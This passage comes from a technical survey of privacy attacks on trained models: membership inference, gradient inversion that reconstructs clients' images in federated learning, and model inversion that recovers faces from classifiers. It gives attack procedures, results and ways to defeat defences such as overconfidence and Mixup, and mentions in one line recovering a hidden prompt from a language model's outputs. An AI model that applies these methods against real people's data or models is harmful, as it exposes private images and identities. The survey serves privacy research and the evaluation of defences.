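The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss. This expression estimates how far, and in which direction, the record would shift the weights. The score uses the size of that shift and its alignment with the shifts from the other training records. To calculate the score, the attacker needs the weights but no message from a victim, because the attacker already holds $r$.

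They turned the score into an attack and compared it with LiRA, a leading black-box attack that trains many comparison models. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, their attack scored 0.703 and LiRA scored 0.644, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they allowed only one false alarm per thousand non-members, their attack found 7.5% of the members and LiRA found 1.0%. On images, the advantage mostly disappeared. LiRA scored higher on handwritten digits, 0.568 to 0.542, and the difference on pictures of clothing was within the margin of error.

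The comparison is also uneven, because the new attack must know all the other records in the training set, and it does much worse without them. To check whether this knowledge explained its success, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to a black-box attack on a smaller version of the shopping data. The black-box attack scored 0.737 and theirs scored 0.791, so access to the weights does seem to have helped. All the models were very small, because computing $H$ for a large network is impractical. The theory also assumes, among other things, that removing one record leaves $H$ almost unchanged and that the training loss does not reach zero.

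Suri and colleagues argue convincingly that the 2019 theorem doesn't cover ordinary neural networks. Their evidence that a realistic attacker gains from having the weights is much weaker, and they recommend their method for privacy audits, where the auditor does have the training data. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes a different white-box attack. It finds the coefficients for candidate records that best account for the model's trained weights, on the expectation that the true training records will have large coefficients. One reason the paper gives for studying such attacks is that many developers now publish their models' full weights.

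## Experiments in which the attacker sees gradients of images

Dividing one gradient by another recovers a single image if the network begins with a fully connected layer. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, so experimenters mainly use gradient matching, a search for an image that would produce the observed gradient. Except where noted, the attacker in these experiments is an honest-but-curious server that knows the weights and receives one client's gradient from a single training step.

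### Searching for an image with the same gradient

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced the version of the search that later attacks modified. The attacker fills a dummy image and a dummy label with random numbers, runs them through the model and computes the gradient. The squared distance between this dummy gradient and the observed one measures how wrong the guess is. The attacker then differentiates the distance with respect to the dummy image and label, changes both to reduce the distance, and repeats, keeping the model's weights fixed. Since the distance already contains a derivative, the search requires second derivatives of the model.

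The one-unit model from the previous section illustrates a single step. The private record is $(2,3)$ with label 1, and its gradient is $-0.731$ for the bias and $(-1.462,-2.193)$ for the weights. An attacker who knows the label starts with the dummy record $(0,0)$. The dummy gradient is $-0.5$ for the bias and $(0,0)$ for the weights, and its squared distance from the real gradient is 7.00. The squared distance falls fastest in the direction $(1.35,2.31)$. Adding half of this vector to the dummy record moves it to $(0.67,1.15)$ and cuts the squared distance to 3.30. Further steps of a suitable size lead to $(2,3)$.

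Zhu and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. The mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on all four, while the error of an earlier method based on an image generator exceeded 0.2. Batches were harder to reconstruct because reordering the images leaves the gradient unchanged. A batch of $N$ images therefore has $N!$ equally good solutions, and the search converged too slowly. Updating one dummy image at a time fixed this for batches of up to eight.

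These successes depended on favourable conditions. Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the smoother sigmoid function, removed strides (which make a convolution skip positions) and gave every network random weights. They wrote that the attack can happen at any time during training, but they didn't test it on a trained network.

*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) reports how well the squared-distance search reconstructs CIFAR-10 images from networks before and after training. On the small convolutional network from the 2019 experiments, the reconstructions had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 46.3 dB when the weights were random, which is close to perfect. After training, the average fell to 13.2 dB. On a ResNet, a deeper network of a kind people use in practice, it was 10.3 dB before training and 6.9 dB after, even though the attacker could restart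 each search 16 times.

### Recovering the labels first

The 2019 search often produced the wrong label, which spoiled the image. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) showed that the attacker can read the label directly from the gradient. Each row of the last layer's weight gradient is the activations entering that layer multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to one class's logit. This derivative is negative only for the true class. ReLU and sigmoid activations are never negative, so the row with negative entries belongs to the true class. With other activations, the attacker can look for the row that points the opposite way from the others.

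This rule was right every time in 1,000 runs on a randomly initialised LeNet. The joint search found the right label in 89.9% of runs on handwritten digits, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on a dataset of 5,749 people's faces. For one face image, knowing the label cut the search from 200 iterations to 90. Zhao and colleagues point out that their rule requires a separate gradient for every record.

*See through Gradients* (Yin, Mallya and colleagues, 2021) extended label recovery to gradients averaged over a batch. An image of a dog contributes large negative values to the "dog" row, while the other images contribute mostly small positive ones, so the negative values tend to survive averaging. Adding up each row can still hide them, so the method takes the smallest entry in each row and, for a batch of $K$ images, chooses the $K$ classes with the lowest values. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs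 in 1,000 classes, this found 99.5% of the labels in validation batches of eight and 98.1% in batches of 96, compared with 96.1% and 82.1% for adding up the rows.

The method assumes that no label occurs twice in a batch. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, a random batch of eight contains a repeated label about 3% of the time, and a batch of 48 does about 68% of the time. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) describes another approach, which uses the size of the gradient to estimate how often each label occurs.

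Repeated labels could also make the images harder to separate. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that the cosine similarity between one image's gradient and the whole batch's gradient rises as more images in the batch share a label. One dummy image can then account for much of what several private images contributed to the batch's gradient.

### Matching the direction and penalising noise

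Geiping and colleagues changed what the search tries to match. They argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already fits an image, while its direction carries more information about the image itself. A well-trained model may produce a gradient of $(0.3,0.4)$ where an untrained one would produce $(3,4)$. The squared distance treats these as very different, but their directions are identical. The new objective uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

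$$\min_{\hat x\in[0,1]^n}\ 1-\frac{\langle\nabla_\theta\ell(f_\theta(\hat x),y),\,g\rangle}{\lVert\nabla_\theta\ell(f_\theta(\hat x),y)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}+\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat x)$$

The last term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckled images. Geiping and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the label $y$. They also updated the image using only the sign of each pixel's derivative, a technique from adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make a classifier misclassify it.

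On the small network, the new search reached 18.0 dB before training, far worse than the 2019 attack, and 18.1 dB after. On the ResNet, it reached 19.8 dB before training and 14.0 dB after. The 2019 attack was better only on the untrained small network, where it had first succeeded.

Geiping and colleagues reconstructed full-size ImageNet photographs one at a time from the gradients of a trained ResNet-152, a much deeper network. The results varied greatly. Two tench, a kind of fish, came out clearly, but a photograph of a black swan leaked almost nothing. According to *A Survey on Gradient Inversion*, only a few of these images are recognisable.

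A reconstruction from a trained network can mix details of a private image with typical features of its class. One reconstructed bird had bluer feathers than the bird in the original photograph, apparently because its class has such feathers in the training data. Objects also moved or appeared twice, which Geiping and colleagues attribute to data augmentation (training on altered copies of images).

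The network's design also affected how well the attacker could reconstruct images. Many convolutional networks add a border of zeros around each image, which helps the attacker work out where objects are. When Geiping and colleagues wrapped the image around at its edges instead, the attacker could no longer locate the object. Widening a ResNet from 16 to 128 channels raised the reconstruction score from 19 dB to almost 23 dB if the attacker could restart the search. Averaging gradients over a batch of 100 small images protected most of them, but several remained recognisable.

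### Batch statistics and several starting points

GradInversion, the attack by Yin and colleagues, targets batches of $224\times224$-pixel ImageNet photographs. It returns to the squared distance, which they found better than cosine, and adds two kinds of guidance.

Batch normalisation rescales a network's features using their mean and variance over the batch. The attacker penalises dummy images whose feature means and variances differ from known values. The attacker also runs eight searches at once from different random starts. Each search tends to put the object in a slightly different place, so the attacker aligns the eight results, averages them and pulls each search towards the average.

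Yin and colleagues tested this on a trained ResNet-50 with batches of eight. The starting noise scored 10.0 dB. Gradient matching alone raised this to 10.8 dB, adding image priors and batch statistics raised it to 12.1 dB, and adding the eight aligned searches raised it to 12.9 dB. LPIPS, which is lower for closer matches, fell much more clearly, from 1.351 to 0.484.

They also ran DeepInversion, which generates images from the network's weights and the correct labels without using the gradient. It scored 10.1 dB and an LPIPS of 0.728, and its images looked little like the originals. The gradient therefore provided information about these particular photographs that the weights and labels did not.

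GradInversion's best scores depend on extra information. In its main experiments, the attacker receives the exact batch statistics of the private images along with the gradient, as some distributed training systems require. When the attacker had only the network's stored averages over its training data, GradInversion dropped to 11.2 dB, below the cosine attack's 11.7 dB on the same test. Its LPIPS was still better, at 0.633 against 0.749. The discussion of realistic training covers later audits of this assumption.

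Yin and colleagues tested whether the reconstructions identify particular photographs by finding each one's nearest match among similar images in the dataset. At a batch size of 48, the nearest match was the original about 28% of the time. The share nearly doubled for batches of images with unusually large gradients, so some people's images can be much more exposed than the average success rate suggests.

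### Inverters trained on other images

All these attacks start a new search for every gradient. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead train a neural network to do the inversion. The attacker takes auxiliary images, computes their gradients on the shared model, and trains the inverter to turn each gradient back into its image. For batches, the training loss uses the ordering of the outputs that best matches the originals. If the gradient is too long, the attacker randomly assigns its entries to a smaller number of bins and sums each bin.

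Wu and colleagues trained the inverter on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked 1,000 others. They compared the inverter with the cosine search and with GIAS, a 2021 attack that searches among the outputs of an image generator and then adjusts the generator itself. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Network | Batch size | Cosine search | GIAS | Trained inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1 | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
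| LeNet | 4 | 0.105 | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| ResNet20 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| ResNet20 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.086 | 0.038 |

The generator did best on the small network and the inverter on the larger one. The inverter was nearly as good with 5,000 auxiliary images as with 50,000, but it failed when those images came only from classes absent from the private data. Expanding the auxiliary set with artificial images of similar spatial frequencies brought the error on LeNet back down to 0.015, so the attacker doesn't necessarily need examples of the private classes.

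*Gradient Inversion Transcript* (GIT; Chen and Liu, 2025) gives the inverter a structure that mirrors the attacked model. Training computes gradients from the last layer to the first, and GIT works in the same order, using a small network at each layer to estimate that layer's input from the gradients and from what it has already reconstructed. Unlike a passive server, the attacker doesn't know the weights but can feed images of their choice to one compromised client and record the gradients it sends.

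On LeNet and CIFAR-10, GIT reached an error of 0.010, against 0.015 for the inverter of Wu and colleagues. On ImageNet, GIT's error was 0.039 against 0.043 for a ResNet, and 0.034 against 0.046 for a vision transformer. Training GIT took about one to four hours, after which each reconstruction took a few milliseconds or less. A single cosine search took about half an hour to two hours.

A low squared error can make this kind of attack look better than it is. When several images could be correct, an inverter minimises its expected squared error by returning their average, which is blurred. GIT reconstructed large areas of uniform colour well but complicated scenes badly. On LeNet, it had the lowest squared error of the four attacks compared but a worse LPIPS than two of the others.

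Chen and Liu therefore also used GIT's output as the starting point for a cosine search. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the error was 0.080 for the search alone, 0.032 for GIT alone and 0.002 for the two together. The search matched the same kind of gradient in both cases, so it had failed earlier mainly because it started from a poor point, not because the gradient lacked information. On ImageNet, the combination reduced the ResNet error only to 0.021, or 16.8 dB.

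The comparisons with older attacks are less reliable than these figures make them appear. For single CIFAR-10 images on small convolutional networks, Geiping and colleagues report about 18 dB for their own attack. For the same attack, Wu and colleagues report an error that corresponds to 16.6 dB, and Chen and Liu report 11.3 dB. The networks and settings weren't identical, but the differences are as large as many of the improvements that papers report for new attacks over old ones.

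### Exact recovery of whole batches

Some attacks on fully connected layers recover batches exactly, without searching over pixels. Inactive ReLU units pass back no gradient, so each unit's row of the weight gradient combines only the records that activate it. If only one record activates a unit, dividing that row by the unit's bias gradient recovers the record.

Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, can recover a batch even if every unit responds to several records. Let $X$ hold the $b$ private records as columns, and let $\Delta$ hold the derivative of the loss with respect to each unit's value before ReLU, with one row per unit and one column per record. The weight gradient is then

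$$G=\Delta X^\top$$

and has rank at most $b$. The attacker can factor it into two matrices of the right size, $G=LR$, but $(LQ)(Q^{-1}R)$ gives the same product for any invertible $Q$. To recover the records, they need the $Q$ for which $LQ=\Delta$.

The attacker can do this because $\Delta$ contains zeros. The attacker picks $b-1$ rows of $L$ at random and computes the direction $q$ perpendicular to all of them. If one record left all the units corresponding to those rows inactive, $q$ is a column of $Q$ up to scale, and $Lq$ contains many more zeros than expected by chance. The attacker collects such columns, uses the bias gradient to fix their scale, and checks that the reconstructed records would activate the right units.

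The computation this sampling requires grows quickly with batch size. If each record leaves half the units inactive, the chance that 24 random rows all suit a given record is about one in 17 million. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) puts SPEAR's limit at about 25 images of ImageNet size. SPEAR++, which replaces the sampling with dictionary learning, reaches about 65 records with 1,000 units but fails at 150.

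Their own attack, published in September 2026, is simpler. Suppose unit 1 responds only to record A, unit 2 to A and B, and unit 3 to A, B and C. Dividing unit 1's gradients gives A. The server runs A through its copy of the model, computes A's contribution to the other units' gradients and subtracts it. Unit 2's gradients now contain only B's contribution, so dividing them gives B. Subtracting B's contribution from unit 3's gradients then allows the server to recover C in the same way. The Luby Transform code, a method for repairing lost data, uses the same procedure, known as peeling.

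Subtracting a false record would corrupt everything that follows, so the server has to tell real records from blends. For each candidate, the server computes the bias gradients that the candidate would produce with each possible label. If one label reproduces the observed values, the server accepts both the record and the label. A blend of several records fails this test. The server learns which label belongs to which image, whereas GradInversion obtains only a list of labels for the batch.

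Peeling also avoids a geometric limit on earlier attacks. A unit responds to records on one side of a flat boundary, so it can never respond only to a record that lies in the middle of the others. Attacks that collect isolated records without subtracting them can therefore recover only the outermost ones. Peeling subtracts these, so other records become outermost and can be recovered too.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units. The table gives the share of records that a passive server recovered exactly.

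| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| Phone motion sensors (HARUS) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

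The paper's main result, a recovery rate of 94 to 100% for batches of up to 128, holds for ImageNet and CIFAR-100 but not for the other six datasets. Recovery drops sharply between batch sizes of 128 and 256, because peeling stops as soon as no unit isolates a record. In one batch of 256, five rounds recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 images, a total of 61, before peeling stopped.

The attack needs some units that rarely respond. If every unit responded to each record independently with a probability of one half, the chance that a given unit isolated a record in a batch of 100 would be about $10^{-28}$. In practice, some units respond to almost every image and others only to unusual ones. The attacker therefore recovers the unusual images first. In the ImageNet tests, these were often darker than the rest of the batch.

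The attack works only if the first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU, the loss is cross-entropy, and the client sends the gradient of a single step. The passive tests used randomly initialised first-layer weights, as at the start of training, although the abstract refers to "an honestly trained network". Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave to future work networks that begin with convolutions, such as ResNets, and clients that take several local steps. A malicious server can do better by choosing the biases so that more units isolate a record. It then recovers 98% of ImageNet batches of 300 without auxiliary data.

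### Vision transformers with low-rank updates

Many developers now adapt a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch, and clients often send gradients for only a small part of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a $384\times384$ matrix and a rank of 16, this leaves 12,288 trainable numbers instead of 147,456, so the attacker has correspondingly fewer equations.

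Badiya, Manna and colleagues (*Breaking the Privacy Promise*, 2026) studied LoRA in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together. Numbers called positional embeddings encode where each patch belongs. If these are frozen, the client sends no gradient for them, and the attacker may recover the right patches in the wrong places. An image generator doesn't fully solve this problem, because jumbled or distorted images can produce nearly the same gradient as the original.

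In their attack, published in November 2026, the server adds trainable positional embeddings to every transformer layer after the first. The gradients of these embeddings reveal where the patches belong. The attacker then runs GIAS, matching the gradients of the embeddings, the LoRA matrices and the classification layer.

The tests used an adapted ViT-Small, a compact vision transformer, with one image per gradient. On CIFAR-10, GIAS alone averaged 15.8 dB, and adding the embeddings raised this to 25.9 dB. The average rose from 11.7 to 19.5 dB on faces at $128\times128$ pixels, and from 9.0 to 20.8 dB on cars at $64\times64$ pixels. The benefit depended on the attack having a generator. For two attacks without a generator, the CIFAR-10 score rose only from 15.0 to 16.6 dB (GradViT) or fell slightly (APRIL).

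Badiya and colleagues call the server honest-but-curious because it announces the design and doesn't tamper with the weights or the clients' training. They also report that the embeddings improve the model's accuracy, which would give clients a reason to accept them. Geiping and colleagues would exclude this attacker because they don't allow a server to change the architecture to suit its attack. By that stricter standard, the relevant CIFAR-10 result is the 15.8 dB that GIAS achieved on the unmodified transformer.

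With the rank lowered to 16, the added embeddings still improved GIAS by 10.7 dB. Averaging over more images protected the images more. The embeddings raised the score from 12.1 to 21.0 dB at a batch size of four, but the improvement was much smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32.

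## Experiments in which the attacker sees only predictions

Most prediction attacks start from a trained model rather than a message that a client computed on private data. The usual goal is class reconstruction, in which the attacker picks one person whom a face recogniser can identify and looks for an image that the model confidently assigns to them. To recover a particular record, the attacker needs either the model's prediction for that record or its predictions from before and after training on it.

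### Searching for a confident image

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart published the basic attack on faces in 2015. The attacker follows the input gradient to raise the probability of the target class, denoising and sharpening the image along the way. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) recount in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* that the attack recovered small greyscale faces from shallow models but works badly on deep networks trained on colour photographs.

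In the one-unit model from the section on proofs, the probability for label 1 rises with $x_1-x_2$, so the search moves towards records like $(500,-500)$. The model assigns such a record a probability close to 1, but the record resembles nothing in the training data. According to Zhou and colleagues, the same search on a deep network ends in adversarial images, which score highly but are meaningless to a person.

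Generative Model Inversion (GMI, 2020) searches only among the faces that a generator $G$, trained on public photographs of other people, can produce. The generator turns a short vector $z$, the latent code, into a face, and the attacker optimises $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$\min_z\ \mathcal L(f_\theta(G(z)),y)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{prior}}(z)$$

The first term is small when the model confidently assigns the face to person $y$, and the second penalises codes that produce implausible faces. Changing $z$ can only move the image in directions the generator allows, so any part of the input gradient that points elsewhere has no effect.

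GMI was not very accurate. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) suggests that it gets stuck on isolated images that happen to score well. KED-MI, a 2021 successor, looks for a neighbourhood of high-scoring faces and also uses the target model while training the generator. PLG-MI trains a generator that takes the class as an input, so the attack can search a separate region for each person.

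In Plug and Play Attacks (PPA, 2022), the attacker uses a ready-made StyleGAN, which generates realistic high-resolution faces, instead of training a generator. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The attacker samples random faces and keeps those with the highest probability for the target. They then optimise the latent codes of these faces, randomly transforming each image before showing it to the model. Finally, they keep the faces whose scores stay high under further random changes, which is likely to remove any that score well only at one exact alignment.

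PPA also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the Poincaré loss, to keep the search moving when the model is already confident. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is $p_y-1$. Once the model gives the target a probability of 0.999, this is only $-0.001$, and the search almost stops. The choice of loss also matters against defences, because a defence can make the model confident long before the reconstructed face looks right.

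### Attacks without the weights

Without the weights, the attacker can't compute an input gradient and has to use the model's predictions to decide how to change the latent code $z$. RLB-MI uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent proposes changes to $z$ and receives a reward based on the probabilities the model returns. MIRROR uses a genetic algorithm. According to *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), RLB-MI uses nearly 120,000 queries for each person.

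BREP-MI, the attack by Kahla and colleagues, needs only labels. The attacker generates random faces until the model assigns one to the target. They then pick $N$ random directions $u_n$, usually 32, and query the model at points on a sphere of radius $R$ around the current code:

$$\hat m=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Phi(z+Ru_n)\,u_n$$

Here $\Phi$ is $0$ if the model assigns the face at that point to the target and $-1$ if it doesn't. The attacker moves $z$ in the direction of $\hat m$. Suppose they probe four points, to the east, north, west and south of $z$, and the model assigns only the eastern face to somebody else. Then $\hat m=\tfrac14\times(-1)\times(1,0)=(-0.25,0)$, and the attacker moves west, away from the boundary.

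When all the points on the sphere belong to the target, the attacker enlarges the radius by 30% and continues. The final reconstruction is the centre of the largest sphere the attacker can fit inside the class, because a face far from any boundary should be typical of the person. Results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, supported this. A separate classifier recognised the target in 23% of reconstructions at the starting radius of 2, and in 72% at a radius of 7.4. The rate fell again for the few searches that reached very large spheres, which fits the theory. For a linear model, $\hat m$ approaches the direction of the true gradient as $R$ grows, but in a nonlinear network a large sphere gives a misleading estimate.

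LOKT also uses only labels. The attacker uses the target model's labels to train surrogate models, then runs a white-box attack on the surrogates (Liu and Zhu, 2026, *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*). The attacker holds the surrogates' weights, so the white-box attack requires no further access to the target model.

P2I (Prediction-to-Image), the attack by Liu and colleagues, trains an encoder instead of searching for each person separately. The attacker submits public photographs of strangers to the model and, for each target, selects those with the highest predicted probability of showing that person. The attacker then uses the selected photographs to train the encoder $E$, which turns a prediction $p$ into a StyleGAN latent code, so that the generated image $G(E(p))$ looks like the photograph that produced $p$.

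To attack a person, it seems natural to feed the encoder a prediction of 100% for that person and 0% for everyone else. This almost never worked: accuracy was between 0 and 2% on three datasets. No real photograph produces such a prediction, so the encoder had never seen anything like it. Instead, the attacker encodes the predictions for several selected strangers, after slightly raising the target's probability in each, and averages the resulting codes:

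$$w=\frac{\sum_i \max(p_i)\,w_i}{\sum_i\max(p_i)}$$

Each stranger presumably shares some features with the target, and averaging combines those features. On CelebA, this raised accuracy to 49%, while averaging the predictions before encoding them gave 38%.

P2I reached 71.5% accuracy on one CelebA model, compared with 65.9% for RLB-MI. The 8.5% improvement in the paper's abstract is this 5.6-point gain expressed relative to RLB-MI's accuracy. The reduction in queries is much more impressive. To attack 300 people, P2I needed 130,000 queries, over 99% fewer than RLB-MI's 36 million. P2I also uses the same queries for everyone, so attacking another person takes little extra work. Needing fewer queries matters on commercial services that limit how often a customer may query the model.

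### How much accuracy the attacker loses

Liu and colleagues report results for all of these attacks on the same three face recognisers. Each recogniser distinguishes 1,000 people from CelebA, and the attacker's public photographs show other people from the same dataset. The table gives each attack's accuracy and, for attacks that query the model, the number of queries needed for 300 people.

| Attack | Attacker sees | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | Face.evoLVe | Queries (millions) |
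|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Weights | 18.5% | 30.0% | 25.4% | – |
| KED-MI | Weights | 70.3% | 76.5% | 74.1% | – |
| PLG-MI | Weights | 97.0% | 100% | 99.0% | – |
| MIRROR | Probabilities | 41.3% | 57.0% | 53.0% | 1.85 |
| RLB-MI | Probabilities | 65.9% | 80.4% | 79.3% | 36 |
| P2I | Probabilities | 71.5% | 86.5% | 83.0% | 0.13 |
| BREP-MI | Label | 58.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 17.98 |
| LOKT | Label | 87.3% | 92.1% | 93.9% | 12.66 |
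| LOKT, limited queries | Label | 45.0% | 49.0% | 60.0% | Not given |

The best attacker with only labels did 5 to 10 points worse than the best attacker with the weights. That is a small loss, given that the first sees only one name per query and the second sees the whole model. The loss is much larger if the operator limits queries. LOKT used about 42,000 queries per person, and its accuracy fell by a third to a half when Liu and colleagues allowed it fewer.

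LOKT also beat every attack that sees probabilities. An attacker who receives probabilities can keep only the top label and run LOKT, so the best possible black-box attack must do at least as well. The lower scores of RLB-MI and P2I are therefore due to their methods, not to a lack of information in the probabilities. Kahla and colleagues made the same observation in 2022 when their attack beat a black-box one. The table ranks the attacks, but it is only a rough guide to how the three kinds of access rank.

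The query counts are also rough. Kahla and colleagues say that BREP-MI needs 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person, but the figure in the table works out to about 60,000.

### What attack accuracy measures

On its own, a generator trained without images of the target can produce their face only by chance. If the recogniser covers 1,000 people, a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time, so an accuracy of 70% shows that the attacker learned something from the model. How much they learned is harder to determine, because the score also depends on the generator, the attacker's other tools and the classifier used to judge the results.

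All the attacks in the table used public photographs from the same dataset as the private ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced these public photographs with FFHQ, a different collection of faces, accuracy on Face.evoLVe fell from 83% to 50% for P2I, from 79% to 41% for RLB-MI and from 74% to 44% for KED-MI. Only PLG-MI stayed high, at 94%. Switching to FFHQ can also raise accuracy. On PubFig83, a small dataset that gives the attacker public photographs of just 33 people, BREP-MI reached 66% with a generator trained on those photographs and 80% with one trained on FFHQ. Both experiments changed only the attacker's public photographs.

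P2I also relies on ArcFace, a ready-made face recogniser, to train its encoder. Without ArcFace, accuracy fell from 49% to 3%. The leak is still real, since anyone can obtain such a recogniser, but the score depends on the attacker's other resources as well as on the model.

Peng and colleagues measured how much of the input gradient a generator can use by computing the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the directions in which the generator can move the image. For ordinary models, the cosine was only slightly higher than for a random direction, which has a cosine of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ for a generator with $k$ inputs and an image with $d$ numbers. With 100 inputs and colour images of $64\times64$ pixels, that would be 0.09, and the generator could use less than 1% of the gradient's squared length. By this measure, the generator contributes a great deal to the attack by filtering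 out noise.

Peng and colleagues also argued that models are more vulnerable when their gradients align better with the generator. So far, this alignment has been a poor predictor of which models leak. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested it on models they had not used to fit the relationship. Alignment explained very little of the variation in attack accuracy, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.085. A model's resistance to adversarial images predicted attack accuracy far better, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.60 to 0.74, and the more resistant models leaked more.

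The classifier that scores the reconstructed images can matter even more than the generator. Smith and colleagues scored the same images twice, once with the usual classifier, Inception-v3, and once with an Inception-v3 trained to resist adversarial images. For an undefended model trained on FaceScrub, another dataset of celebrities, accuracy was 82% with the usual classifier and 46% with the resistant one. For a model that had itself undergone strong adversarial training, accuracy was 43% with the usual classifier and 90% with the resistant one.

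Their explanation is that classifiers use two sorts of features. Some are visible, such as the shape of a nose, while others predict the identity but are imperceptible to people. A generator can reproduce the imperceptible ones, and an ordinary judge may identify a face as the target when no human would. It may also miss a visible likeness that the resistant judge detects. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as correct. The gap between the judges varies, and on CelebA they gave similar scores for the undefended model, 46% and 52%. Still, the same pictures can score 43% or 90% depending on the judge, so a difference of a few points between two attacks means very little.

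The ranking can also reverse under other measures, such as the distance from the reconstruction to the nearest private photograph in a network's feature space. On VGG16, P2I did slightly better than PLG-MI by this measure (1,039 against 1,081), even though its accuracy was 25 points lower. LOKT had a distance of 1,247 despite its accuracy of 87%.

### Attacks that stop too early

A low score may mean that a model reveals little, or only that the search failed. To find out which, Smith and colleagues made two simple changes to PPA. They multiplied its learning rate by ten and replaced its loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or a version with a target probability of about 1.05. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the derivative stays near $-0.05$ even when the model assigns the target class a probability of 1, so the attacker always has a gradient to follow.

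These changes raised attack accuracy on 25 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset tested with ResNet-152. On FaceScrub, accuracy against the undefended model rose from 82% to 97%. A defence called negative label smoothing had appeared to limit the attack to 10.5%, but the adapted attack reached 69%. Against another defence, Trap-MID, accuracy rose from 40% to 87%, higher than the original attack's 82% against the undefended model. Earlier experiments that used PPA with its published settings therefore underestimated how much these models reveal, in some cases several times over.

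Zhang and colleagues found why some defences stop the standard attack. The attacker starts from random faces that belong to nobody in the training set. An ordinary model gives these faces an average top probability of 0.42, which leaves plenty of room for the probability to rise as the face comes to resemble the target. Three defences raised this average to between 0.60 and 0.90, so the search reached near-certainty while the face still looked like someone else, and the gradient shrank.

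They confirmed this by dividing the defended models' logits by a constant, called the temperature, which lowers confidence without changing any predicted label. As they increased the temperature from 4 to 35, attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. Making an ordinary model overconfident by doing the reverse reduced attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. An attacker who holds the weights can divide the logits on their own copy, so overconfidence offers little protection against anyone who thinks to do this. Overconfidence also makes the model worse at its job, since a face recogniser that is nearly certain about strangers will match them to people on its list.

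Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup instead, a common technique that trains a model on blends of two images and their labels. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, Mixup cut the accuracy of PPA from 86% to 11%, without making the model overconfident about people it wasn't trained on. Smith and colleagues also trained a Mixup model with the same dataset and architecture. Standard PPA reached 49% on their model, so the two models evidently differ. But the adapted attack reached 91% on it, which is a good reason not to trust a low score from standard PPA.

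Quantisation can produce the same illusion. To save memory and computation, developers often round a model's weights and activations to a few bits. A rounded function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative there is zero and a white-box search may have no gradient to follow. Liu and Zhu saw this when they ran PLG-MI on 8-bit palmprint recognisers. The failure doesn't measure how much the predictions reveal, so they used black-box and label-only attacks for their main tests.

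They counted a reconstruction as a success only if both the attacked model and an independent classifier recognised the intended identity. At 4 bits, the success of RLB-MI fell from 58% to 54% on faces and from 91% to 34% on irises. The iris model's own accuracy had collapsed from 95% to 21%, however, so it was hardly a useful model any more. On palmprints, the results moved in no consistent direction:

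| Precision | Model's accuracy | RLB-MI success | BREP-MI success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.0% | 54% | 20% |
| 8 bits | 98.0% | 40% | 30% |
| 6 bits | 98.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 4 bits | 60.1% | 32% | 20% |

Rounding the weights is not guaranteed to make the predictions reveal less, because the model computes new predictions from the original input. If the operator instead rounded the finished predictions, the data processing inequality ensures that they would reveal no more than before. Liu and Zhu derived a bound on the change caused by rounding the weights, but it allows an increase as well as a decrease.

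### Recovering a record from its prediction

Suppose the attacker obtains the probabilities that a model returned for somebody else's photograph. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a second network to turn such predictions back into images. As Zhou and colleagues set out, the attacker submits auxiliary images $x_i$ to the model, collects the predictions, and trains a decoder $D$ to undo them:

$$\min_D\ \sum_i\lVert D(f_\theta(x_i))-x_i\rVert^2$$

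The decoder then reconstructs an image from any prediction in a single pass. The same approach can recover a hidden prompt from a language model's token probabilities.

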